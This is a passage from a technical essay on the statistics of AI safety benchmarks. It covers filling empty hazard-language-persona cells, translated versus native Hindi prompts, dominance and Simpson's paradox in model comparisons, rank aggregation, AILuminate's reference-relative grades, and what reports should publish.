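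Another of their results understates the method's error. For each of 27 newer models, they trained only on earlier releases, revealed some of the model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one revealed score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But these medians count revealed scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, 40% of its errors are automatically zero, and the reported median is only about the 17th percentile of the errors on scores the method had to predict. The first test's figure of 4.6 points is fairer.

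In the same study, GPT-5.5 predicted hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 when it wasn't. The names probably helped because the model could recall published results, which don't exist for a cell that nobody has run.

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests a neural network, MatrixFormer, on the BenchPress scores. For each held-out model, MatrixFormer is given up to 15 scores and predicts the rest. Its root-mean-square error was 0.907, only about a quarter lower than the 1.179 for kernel ridge regression, an older method that did little better than predicting each benchmark's average.

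#### Harm rates are a harder target

An error of 4.6 points is tolerable for a coding score of 70%, but it would make a prediction useless for an unsafe rate of 2%, because the prediction could as easily be 0% as 6%. The same problem with small numbers appears in the BenchPress matrix, where predictions of OmniDocBench scores from the most closely correlated benchmark had a median error of 2.4 points but a median relative error of 132%.

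Safety scores may also follow a different pattern from other benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured how well each benchmark could be predicted from the one most correlated with it. The median correlation was 0.97. The lowest was 0.62, for a safety suite whose best predictor was a programming test. This is only one benchmark, and some of these correlations rest on as few as five models, but the result fits the suspicion that developers' choices about what to refuse vary more than their models' general ability does.

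*LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) extends the method to tables with more than two dimensions, which suits a benchmark crossed by hazard, persona and model. In its data on several kinds of task, three patterns accounted for about 95% of the variation, measured by sums of squares. Estimates that used data from other tasks had a small bias but much less variance than estimates made separately for each task. In safety work, however, the remaining 5% could include a single cell where one model fails badly, and a low-rank fit smooths away such a failure for the same reason that partial pooling does.

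#### Cells that are empty for every model

Matrix completion needs at least some scores in a column. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that errors rose when they removed three-quarters of the scores available for the benchmark they were predicting. An entirely empty column is the limiting case, and the method's own formula shows what happens. The program chooses the u and v terms to minimise

Σ (observed score − predicted score)² + λ(Σu² + Σv²),

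where the first sum covers observed scores only. If no model has a score in column b, then v_b1 and v_b2 appear nowhere except in the penalty, which is smallest when both are zero. The offset c_b would be the average of no scores at all. Software may still print a number for the column, but it will come from a default setting.

The seven empty cells of v0.5 are all of this kind, because every model answered the same prompts. Testing a hundred more models on those prompts would add a hundred rows but leave the seven columns empty. An analyst could tell the program which hazard and persona each column represents, so that it could learn from related columns. This is reasonable, but it brings back the additive model or a related hierarchical model, along with the assumption about how hazard and persona combine.

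Filling in missing cells from other models' results is better suited to a benchmark that some models have only partly completed. If a fault deleted one model's responses to the Tamil prompts but twelve other models have answered them, those twelve models' results can show which Tamil cells tend to be difficult.

### Translated and rewritten prompts

Writing new prompts is the only one of the four options that yields model responses for the missing cell. But if the prompts are translations or machine-made rewrites of existing ones, the evaluator has imputed the prompts instead of the rate. This assumes that they draw unsafe responses as often as prompts written by the people the cell is meant to represent.

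For languages, that assumption means that the translations are as natural as a native speaker's requests and that they cover what native speakers would ask. Ghosh and colleagues describe AILuminate's planned French, Hindi and Chinese versions as "equivalent" to the English one, which could mean the same requests in another language or equally relevant requests for another country. Translated prompts are better for measuring the effect of language alone because they hold the request fixed. Prompts written by native Hindi speakers are better for estimating how a model will treat Hindi speakers.

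Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) shows how much of the content can be local. In six workshops, 24 experts helped produce the two sets of Hindi prompts for MLCommons. Their hate prompts drew on caste, India's system of reserved places in public institutions, and a false rumour about B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of the constitution. A translator working from American prompts would have no reason to write any of these. Under sex-related crimes, Tattle also included acid attacks, caste honour killings and marital rape, which is not an offence in India, so the Hindi cell covers a somewhat different list of acts from the English one.

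Native prompts also involve some imputation, because "native" here mostly describes where the ideas came from. Of the hate prompts, the experts wrote 359 in full. Tattle's staff wrote 223 from stereotypes that the experts described, and generated 419 from templates. Experts could write in English or in Hindi with Latin letters, and the team used machine translation, with human review, to put the prompts into standard Hindi script.

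The project's supporters regard this as a clear improvement on translation. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), whose lead author helped with the project, says that Tattle wanted to demonstrate the need for a feminist approach over machine translation or a lay understanding of the language. *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that translated capability benchmarks often measure how well a model understands translated English. Both papers give good reasons to doubt that the prompts are equivalent, but neither estimates how much the unsafe rates differ. That would require running the same models on Tattle's prompts and on ordinary suppliers' Hindi prompts for the same two hazards.

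There is better evidence that wording matters when the content stays the same. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) presented the same comments about disabled people in English, casual Hindi and formal Hindi. Disabled people in India judged them about equally harmful in all three versions. Western language models rated them less toxic in Hindi than in English, and more harmful in casual Hindi than in formal Hindi. The models were judging comments rather than answering requests, so the finding applies most directly to automatic evaluators. It also means that a translator's choice between formal and casual Hindi could change a cell's measured rate.

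*IndicSafe* (2026) had native speakers translate English prompts into 12 South Asian languages and found that responses to the same prompt received different safety labels in different languages. Some of these differences may be due to labelling, since the instructions allowed annotators to use Google Translate when they needed it. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) instead had native speakers write short prompts in Kazakh, some about situations specific to Kazakhstan, and then translated the prompts into English.

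Combining the two directions would separate the effect of language from the effect of content. The table gives invented unsafe rates for such a design.

| Where the request came from | Asked in English | Asked in Hindi |
|---|---:|---:|
| English-speaking writers | 2% | 5% |
| Hindi-speaking writers | 4% | 12% |

An evaluator who filled the Hindi cell with translated English requests would report 5%, but the rate on native Hindi requests is 12%. Comparing English requests in English with Hindi requests in Hindi would give a gap of ten points. Language accounts for three of those points if the English requests are held fixed, and eight if the Hindi requests are. The design needs native writers for at least a sample of prompts, so it is expensive to repeat in every language. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to set priorities,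 by contrasting what models can do in each Indian language with how people use those languages.

A model asked to rewrite harmful prompts may refuse. Truong and colleagues lost a fifth of the prompts in one harmless test to such refusals. With requests for weapons or abuse, a model is most likely to refuse or soften the worst ones, which would leave the new cell with milder requests than the original. Evaluators can check for this by counting refusals for each hazard and having people compare a sample of rewrites with the originals. Rewrites and translations are also derived from existing prompts, so they add fewer independent requests than their number suggests.

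### Testing predictions on hidden cells

Checking a prediction for an empty cell requires running prompts in it. Without doing that, an evaluator can still test the prediction method by treating a filled cell as empty, predicting its rate from the other cells and comparing the prediction with the observed rate. Repeating this for each filled cell shows how well the method works on this benchmark.

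Suppose two more hazards, C and D, have prompts from both kinds of user. The table shows the predictions we get when we hide each malicious-user cell in turn and estimate it from the average gap between the two kinds of user in the other two hazards.

| Hazard | Typical user | Malicious user (hidden) | Predicted, percentage points | Predicted, log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1% | 4% | 11.5% | 3.7% |
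| C | 3% | 10% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| D | 6% | 20% | 11.0% | 19.7% |

The average error is 6.0 points on the percentage-point scale and 0.6 on the log-odds scale, so log-odds are clearly the better choice for these invented rates. Using log-odds with all three hazards gives a prediction of 30% for the empty cell in hazard B. The evidence is limited because hazard B's typical-user rate of 10% is higher than any in the test, and three successful predictions don't rule out an exception.

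A test of matrix completion should hide cells in the same way the real gaps arose. If a cell is empty for every model, the test must hide it for every model. Hiding random entries leaves other models' results in the same column, which makes the missing entries much easier to predict. Most published tests hide entries at random. *N²* (2025), for instance, did so with results for 15 models on 57 tasks under 100 prompt templates, although it recommends that future tests include structured gaps.

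The evaluator also has to hide the cell before making any choices, because the error will look too small if the hidden rate influenced the scale, the number of patterns or the strength of a prior. The report should give the typical and largest errors, both in points and as a proportion of the true rate, along with the error of a simple average for comparison. Some of the error comes from sampling noise in the hidden cell. An observed rate of 10% from 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 3 points, so even a perfect prediction of the underlying rate would usually miss the observed rate by a point or two.

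In v0.5, this procedure could test predictions for malicious users, who appear in six hazards, but not for vulnerable users, who appear in only one.

When predictions can't be tested, disagreement between methods is a warning that they may be wrong. Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined this disagreement with measures of how much data supported each prediction, and ranked the predictions by expected error. The fifth with the lowest expected error had a median error of 1.8 points. By that standard, the 18-point gap between the two original predictions for hazard B is a reason to write the prompts.

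#### Gaps that the test can't cover

Good results on hidden cells support filling empty cells only if the empty cells are like the filled ones, and structural empty cells are not. A statistical model can predict a rate for a structural empty cell, since it needs only a term for each level, but the cell has no true rate and should stay blank.

With outcome-dependent missingness, a method can predict the observed cells well and still be badly wrong about the missing ones. Suppose a table has ten cells, and a provider's filter has withheld every response in two of them because the exchanges looked dangerous. The other eight have rates between 2% and 6%, and the method predicts each one to within a percentage point when that cell is hidden. It will predict about 4% for the two missing cells. If the model's unfiltered rate there is actually 40%, the test results will be the same, because the test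 includes only cells that the filter left alone.

Public score tables may have the same weakness. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that popular models and popular benchmarks are overrepresented in their table, and many of the scores come from the models' own developers. If developers tend to leave out poor results, an error of 4.6 points on published scores is weak evidence of the error on unpublished ones. The remedy is to obtain some of the missing responses, for example by running a random sample of the blocked prompts without the filter. Even 50 responses from each lost cell would easily distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 40%.

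## When two models can be compared

A buyer choosing between two models often cares more about which is safer than about either model's exact rate. If both models answered the same prompts, unequal cell sizes affect the weights in both scores equally, so the comparison is fair for that mix of prompts. The models may rank differently on another mix.

### The dominance rule

Let p_Ac and p_Bc be the rates of models A and B in cell c. For any weights w_c, their scores differ by

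S_A − S_B = Σ w_c (p_Ac − p_Bc).

If model A is at least as safe as model B in every observed cell, A's score is at least as good under every weighting of those cells, because weights are never negative. This is the dominance rule. If A is safer in one cell and B in another, the profiles cross, and either model can be made to look safer by putting all the weight on the cell where it is safer.

Suppose A is unsafe on 1% of typical-user prompts and 6% of malicious ones, while B is unsafe on 3% and 4%. If a fraction m of the weight goes to malicious users, the difference is

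S_A − S_B = (1 − m)(1 − 3) + m(6 − 4) = 4m − 2 points.

The models tie at 3.5% when half the users are malicious. A is safer below that share, and B above it. In the six v0.5 rows that include both typical and malicious users, malicious users supply between 65% and 97% of the prompts, so B would be rated safer in every row on pooled scores. With a target of 10% malicious users, A would be rated safer, at 1.5% compared with 3.1% for B.

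An evaluator who doesn't know m should still use the same m for both models. If m could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, A's score runs from 1.5% to 4.0% and B's from 3.1% to 3.6%. Subtracting B's range from A's gives a difference between −2.1 and +0.9 points, but those extremes compare A under one mix of users with B under another. With the same m for both, the difference runs from −1.6 to +0.4 points. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which concerns visibility in AI-generated answers, makes this point with two fictional systems. It also warns that evaluators must justify the permitted weights before they see the results, because they could otherwise choose the range that favours the model they prefer.

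*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026), a paper on testing economic models, limits the range in another way. It lets each item's weight vary, for instance between half and twice its baseline, and accepts an ordering only if it holds across that range. The result depends heavily on the baseline. With the v0.5 prompt counts as the baseline, the malicious share for child sexual exploitation could run from 32% to 82%, which includes the tie. For hate it could run only from 95% to 99%, so B's lead would look secure, although the cell rates are the same in both rows. The baseline should therefore be a plausible target population rather than the prompt counts.

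Published leaderboards can be sensitive to weights too. *BenchScope* (2026) varied the weights on six capability benchmarks covering more than 4,500 models. The top model changed 12% of the time when the weights stayed close to equal and 63% of the time when they were very uneven. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. A leaderboard of that size probably has many near-ties at the top, so a comparison of two models chosen in advance should be more stable.

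### Dominance in noisy data

The dominance rule applies to true rates, but observed rates can cross by chance. Suppose A is truly safer in all 14 filled cells of v0.5, and each cell has enough prompts to show the right order 90% of the time. If the cells are independent, all 14 will show the right order only 23% of the time. One or two cells in the opposite order are therefore weak evidence that the true rates cross.

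A convincing claim of reversal needs good evidence that model A is better in one cell and model B is better in another. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) applies this standard to language models used as judges. In 7 of 15 pairs, each model scored better than the other in one language, and both differences were statistically significant. For example, GPT-4o scored about 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 in English and 11 points lower in Spanish. The tests probably overstate the evidence somewhat, because they use the two languages out of eight with the strongest reversal and appear to correct only for the number of model pairs. Still, gaps this large suggest that a ranking in English can be a poor guide to the ranking in Spanish.

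Identical prompts also make the comparison more precise, if the analyst uses the pairing. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, A fails 30 and B fails 20, including 15 that both fail. Only the other 20 prompts separate the models, 15 against A and 5 against B. If b is the number that only A fails, c the number that only B fails and n the total, the standard error of the difference is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n,

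or 0.45 points here. Treating the two sets of responses as unrelated would give 0.70. The difference is 1.0 point, so its 95% interval is 0.1 to 1.9 with pairing and −0.4 to 2.4 without.

The formula assumes independent prompts. When prompts share a source, the analyst can resample whole sources and recompute both models' scores each time. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that diagnose data problems, ran seven models twice on the same 64 tasks and resampled the 13 environments the tasks come from. It found that the best and worst models are clearly distinct, but models ranked next to each other in the middle are not. For v0.5, the natural units to resample would be its 725 sentence fragments.

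### Scores the rule doesn't cover

The dominance rule works for averages of cell rates, but some common measures are not such averages. One is AUROC, which researchers often use to rate automatic evaluators. It is the chance that an evaluator gives a random unsafe response a higher danger score than a random safe one. Because the two responses can come from different cells, one evaluator can have a higher AUROC than another in every cell but a lower AUROC overall.

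Suppose one evaluator scores English responses 1 if safe and 2 if unsafe, and Hindi responses 5 if safe and 6 if unsafe. Its AUROC is perfect within each language, but it gives every safe Hindi response a higher score than every unsafe English one. If the languages are equally common and half the responses in each are unsafe, its pooled AUROC is 75%. A second evaluator with an AUROC of 80% both within each language and across languages would have a higher pooled AUROC, even though it is worse in each language.

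Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) prove in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* that one score can beat another on every mixture of up to m groups and still lose on a mixture of more groups, so checking only the smaller mixtures isn't enough. They also compared 35 methods for flagging a language model's wrong answers. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method won on each of the four tasks separately but lost on some mixture of them. Adjusting each method's scores to have a similar distribution in every task removed all 66 reversals.

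### What empty cells add

A model that dominates another in the observed cells may still do worse in the empty ones. If the cells that are empty for both models have a total weight of W, the difference between the models' overall scores could be up to W higher or lower than the observed cells contribute. This range is 2W wide, twice as wide as the range for a single model's score.

Suppose model A's unsafe rate is two points lower than B's in every filled cell of v0.5, and all 21 cells count equally. The filled cells give A a lead of 1.3 points, but the seven empty ones could move the difference by up to 33 points either way. A's lead is certain only if neither model's rate in the empty cells could exceed 4%. That might be reasonable to assume for some hazards, but nobody can check it from the v0.5 results.

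### When one model skipped a cell

The gaps in v0.5 are the same for every model, but pooled scores can mislead when one model has responses in a cell and the other has none. Suppose A gives unsafe responses to 2% of 500 English prompts and 20% of 500 prompts in a second language. B gives unsafe responses to 4% of the English prompts and has no responses in the second language. The pooled scores are 11% for A and 4% for B, although A did better on the English prompts, the only ones both models answered.

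This is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison within every group reverses when the groups are combined. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) uses a typical example as a test question. One university department has a higher admission rate than another among science applicants and among humanities applicants, but a lower rate overall, because the two departments attract different mixes of applicants.

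Suppose someone now runs B on 50 prompts in the second language and finds 15 unsafe responses, or 30%. A is safer in both languages, but B has the lower pooled unsafe rate, at 35/550, or 6.4%, against 11% for A. The dominance rule doesn't prevent this reversal, because pooling gives the second language half the weight in A's score and only 9% in B's. This is Simpson's paradox, which can't occur when both models get identical prompts and no responses are lost, but if B had no second-language prompts, we couldn't tell whether it had occurred.

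The table shows what several remedies would conclude from the original results. All except the first two give the languages equal weight.

| Treatment of B's missing cell | A | B | Safer model |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pool whatever exists | 11% | 4% | B |
| Use shared cells only | 2% | 4% | A |
| Allow any rate from 0 to 100% | 11% | 2% to 52% | Undecided |
| Count it as refusals | 11% | 2% | B |
| Combine rankings by language | First | Second | A |
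| Predict it by linking | 11% | 19% | A |

Comparing models only on the cells they share is the safest choice, because it supports a claim about English and leaves out the second language. It becomes less useful when a benchmark covers many models, since each new model can shrink the set of shared cells. Comparing models pair by pair keeps more data, but different pairs are then compared on different cells, and the results may not produce one consistent ranking.

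The bounds leave open which model is safer, and the answer depends on B's missing rate. B's equal-weight score is the average of that rate and 4%, so A is safer if the missing rate is above 18%. Testing B on just 20 independent prompts could help. If none of the responses were unsafe, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the missing rate would be 14%, low enough to favour B.

Counting missing responses as refusals makes sense only if someone sent the prompts. Even if a provider's filter blocked all 500, the resulting 0% unsafe rate would also mean that people couldn't use B in that language. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that v0.5 doesn't test whether models wrongly refuse harmless prompts, so a system could earn a perfect score on it by refusing everything. Publishing the share of blocked prompts beside the unsafe rate would show when a low rate is due to blocking.

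### Combining rankings

Rankings avoid some problems with averages, because a model's position on one test doesn't depend on how hard the other tests are. Himmi and colleagues' method averages all the complete rankings consistent with the observed scores and combines the tasks with a Borda count. The Borda count adds up how often each system ranks ahead of the others and orders the systems by their totals.

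Suppose a third model, C, was unsafe on 6% of the English prompts and 10% of those in the second language. A model gets one point for each model it beats, and B's missing result counts as equally likely to rank first, second or third.

| Model | English rate | Second-language rate | English points | Second-language points | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2% | 20% | 2 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
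| B | 4% | Missing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 6% | 10% | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The average of the available rates would put B first, C second and A last. The Borda count puts A first, B second and C last. B's true place depends on its missing result. B would come first if the missing rate were 5% and last if it were 25%.

The method also has two weaknesses that matter for safety. It ignores the size of the differences, so A's four-point advantage over C in English counts as much as C's ten-point advantage in the second language. B's presence also changes the order of A and C, which would tie with one win each without it. B comes between them in English, which adds a full point to A's lead there, while its unknown position in the second language adds only a third of a point to C's lead.

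*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which treats leaderboards as elections, points out that this kind of instability violates a condition Kenneth Arrow set out in 1950. It also analyses an alternative method, which counts the tasks on which one model does at least as well as another. Under this method, A and C tie whether or not B is included. But majority comparisons can be circular, so that each of three models beats one of the other two and loses to the other.

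Himmi and colleagues tested their method by deleting scores at random from four collections of language tasks. When 5% to 40% of the scores were missing, the Borda rankings stayed closer to their complete versions than rankings by average score did. The advantage was more than 0.10 in Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. This is evidence of stability rather than accuracy, because each method's rankings were compared only with its own rankings from the complete scores. The two methods ranked the same system first in only 10% to 52% of cases, depending on the collection.

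Random deletion is also less harmful than the gaps in real comparisons. In the simulations of *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025), items were mostly compared with others of similar strength. Borda scores did poorly in all three scenarios because they mainly reflected how each item did against those similar items. A safety leaderboard would have the same problem if developers submitted only their strongest models to its hardest tests.

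*ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) treats every prompt as a voter. It fits a Plackett-Luce model, which gives each AI model a strength γ and sets the probability that model i beats model j at γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j). A chain of comparisons must connect all the models. On four existing leaderboards, the resulting rankings agreed with the rankings by average score with a τ between 0.64 and 0.99. The paper reports that the method still works with 95% of the measurements missing, but the guarantee it cites for sparse data assumes that comparisons are sampled uniformly at random.

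*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) later tested Plackett-Luce rank aggregation on small subsets of questions that every model had answered. The method did no better than the plain average, which suggests that rank aggregation is worth using only when some results are missing.

Giving each prompt one vote has two drawbacks for harm benchmarks. Malicious hate prompts would get 62% of the votes in v0.5, the same weight they have in a pooled score. Prompts that both models answer safely also wouldn't affect the comparison. If A alone fails 15 prompts and B alone fails 5, B's estimated strength is three times A's, whether the benchmark has 1,000 prompts or 100,000. The order may be right, but a buyer would still need each model's failure rate.

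### Linking through overlapping tests

Schools compare pupils who sat different exams by using questions that the exams have in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to AI models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and fitted

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

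Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with them. Because the scale depends on this overlap, Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They also had to fix an arbitrary zero and unit, since adding the same amount to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged.

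If both languages in the earlier example have the same slope, linking is the same as an additive model in log-odds. A's odds of an unsafe response are 12.25 times as high in the second language as in English. Multiplying B's English odds by 12.25 gives an estimate of 34% for its missing unsafe-response rate in the second language, and an equal-weight score of 19%.

The prediction that A is safer in the second language follows from the assumption of a common scale. With positive slopes, the model with the higher C does better on every test, so the formula rules out the possibility that each model does better on some tests. Often the comparison is meant to test that possibility. Overlapping tests can show that a common scale fits badly, but in this example English is the only test both models took.

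Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. They found that several Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The formula fitted most benchmarks reasonably well, with an average R² of 0.71 among those with more than 25 scores, but it may fit harm rates less well.

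A linked ranking still depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tested this by adding four copies of each of eight benchmarks to a linked ranking. With equal weights, models moved by about two places on average, and one moved by 73. When the copies shared a single benchmark's weight throughout the calculation, no model moved. In practice, tests that are only similar are harder to recognise. Weights based on where the benchmarks came from still left one model 51 places from its original position.

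### Grades relative to a reference

AILuminate compares each system with a reference. Ghosh and colleagues divide the system's percentage of unsafe responses by the reference's and call the result S*. A system gets Very Good if S* is at most 0.5, Good between 0.5 and 1.5, Fair from 1.5 to just under 3, and Poor from 3 upwards. The top grade, Excellent, requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference's rate.

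Let r_c be the reference's rate in cell c. When both scores are pooled over the same prompts,

S* = Σ n_c p_c / Σ n_c r_c = Σ v_c (p_c / r_c), where v_c = n_c r_c / Σ n_k r_k.

So S* is an average of the ratios in the individual cells, and each cell's weight is its share of the reference's unsafe responses. Equal prompt counts don't make these weights equal. (If the reference has no unsafe responses in a cell, the ratio there is undefined, and the second form no longer works.)

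Suppose the reference responds unsafely to 1% of prompts from naive users and 9% of prompts from knowledgeable users, with equal numbers of prompts from each group. Another system responds unsafely to 6% of prompts from both groups. Its unsafe rate with naive users is six times the reference's, but that cell has only 10% of the weight, so S* is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1.2, and the grade is Good. Weighting the two ratios equally would give 3.3, or Poor, but that average would be very unstable whenever the reference had few failures. The ratios and counts for each cell are more informative than either average.

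The reference is also a composite. Ghosh and colleagues take the two safest systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and use the worse of their two scores for each hazard and, separately, for the overall grade. This can produce inconsistent grades. Suppose one system is unsafe on 1% of prompts in six hazards and 3% in the other six, and the second system has the opposite pattern. The reference is then 3% for every hazard but 2% overall. A system that is unsafe on 3% of prompts in every hazard would be graded Good on all twelve hazards (S* = 1) but Fair overall (S* = 1.5).

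An evaluator's false alarms push the ratio of a system's unsafe response rate to the reference's towards one. If the true rates are 3% and 1%, S* should be 3, which is Poor. An evaluator that also flags 2% of safe responses would report 4.9% and 3.0%, for a ratio of 1.7 and a grade of Fair. Ghosh and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that evaluator errors matter less for grades because they affect the reference too.

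#### Pooled or worst category

AILuminate's overall grade pools the responses from all twelve hazards, while v0.5 used the model's lowest hazard grade. Vidgen and colleagues chose the lowest to reduce the risk of overstating a model's safety. Five of their thirteen models got the worst overall grade, High risk. Three of these were High risk in every hazard category, and the other two were High risk in only some.

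A pooled grade can hide a weakness in one hazard. Suppose the reference is unsafe on 1% of prompts in eleven hazards and 9% in the twelfth, with equal numbers of prompts in each. Another system has the same rates except in weapons, where it is unsafe on 6% of prompts instead of 1%. Its weapons grade is Poor, but its overall unsafe rate is 25/20, or 1.25, times the reference's, so its overall grade is Good. Under the v0.5 rule, its overall grade would be Poor.

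The worst-category rule is much more vulnerable to chance. Suppose a system and the reference both have a true rate of 1% in all twelve hazards, and the reference's observed rate is exactly 1%. With 1,000 independent prompts per hazard, the system has about an 8% chance of giving 15 or more unsafe responses in any one hazard, which is enough for a grade of Fair. The chance of at least one Fair among the twelve is nearly two-thirds, while the chance of reaching 1.5 times the reference rate on the pooled 12,000 prompts is negligible.

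If one system is at least as safe as another in every cell and both are graded against the same reference, neither rule can give the first system a worse grade than the second. The rules can rank two systems differently when each is safer than the other in some cells. For those systems, I would trust the hazard grades more than either overall grade, provided the report gives their intervals.

### When the benchmark changes

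A model's score can change between versions of a benchmark even if the model stays the same. AILuminate v1.0 dropped the typical-user prompts that were in v0.5. The hypothetical model described earlier, which is unsafe on 1% of typical-user prompts and 4% of malicious ones, would score 2.9% for child sexual exploitation in v0.5. It would score 4.0% on a version without typical users if the new prompts were as difficult as the old malicious ones.

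The grades also changed meaning. The table compares the two scales for some example ratios, assuming that the unsafe rate is above 0.1%.

| Ratio to the reference | v0.5 grade | AILuminate v1.0 grade |
|---:|---|---|
| 0.4 | Moderate-Low risk | Very Good |
| 1.0 | Moderate risk | Good |
| 2.5 | Moderate-High risk | Fair |
| 3.5 | Moderate-High risk | Poor |
| 5.0 | High risk | Poor |

The references also differ, and Ghosh and colleagues expect AILuminate's reference to become safer over time. A system could therefore drop a grade without changing. Grades from different dates are comparable only if the reference, evaluator and prompts stayed the same.

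The best way to separate progress from changes to the test is to run at least one old model on the new version. Suppose lower scores are safer, and an old model scored 2.9% on the old version and scores 4.0% on the new one, while its successor scores 3.2% on the new one. The published scores, 2.9% and 3.2%, would suggest that safety got slightly worse, but on the same test the successor is 0.8 points better. If the old model is no longer available, running the successor on the old prompts also works, as long as its developer hasn't trained it on them. When neither is possible, the models can still be compared on the cells covered by prompts common to both versions.

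### What to publish

A reader can check a comparison between two models only if the benchmark report includes the following information.

| Information to publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of prompts in each cell, and of separate sources behind them | Find thin and empty cells |
| Unsafe responses in each cell, for each model | Check for dominance and apply other weights |
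| Weights behind each headline score, with the reason for them | Recalculate the score and judge whether it suits their use |
| Planned, blocked, failed and scored responses in each cell, for each model | See whether the gaps differ between models |
| The rule for scoring blocked and failed responses | Recalculate the comparison under another rule |
| Any predicted rates, marked as predictions | Remove them |
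| Prompts that both models failed, in each cell, for each pair of models | Calculate a paired interval |
| Intervals for the differences, allowing for shared sources | Tell a real difference from chance |
| The reference's results in each cell, with the versions of the reference, prompts and evaluator | Recalculate a relative grade and compare it with later ones |

A benchmark can publish all of this while keeping its prompts secret. The paired counts are the largest item, but each pair of models needs only one number per cell, the number of prompts that both models failed. Readers can subtract it from each model's total failures in that cell to get the number of prompts that only that model failed. For 20 models and AILuminate's 24 cells, that makes 190 × 24 = 4,560 numbers, which would fit in a small spreadsheet.
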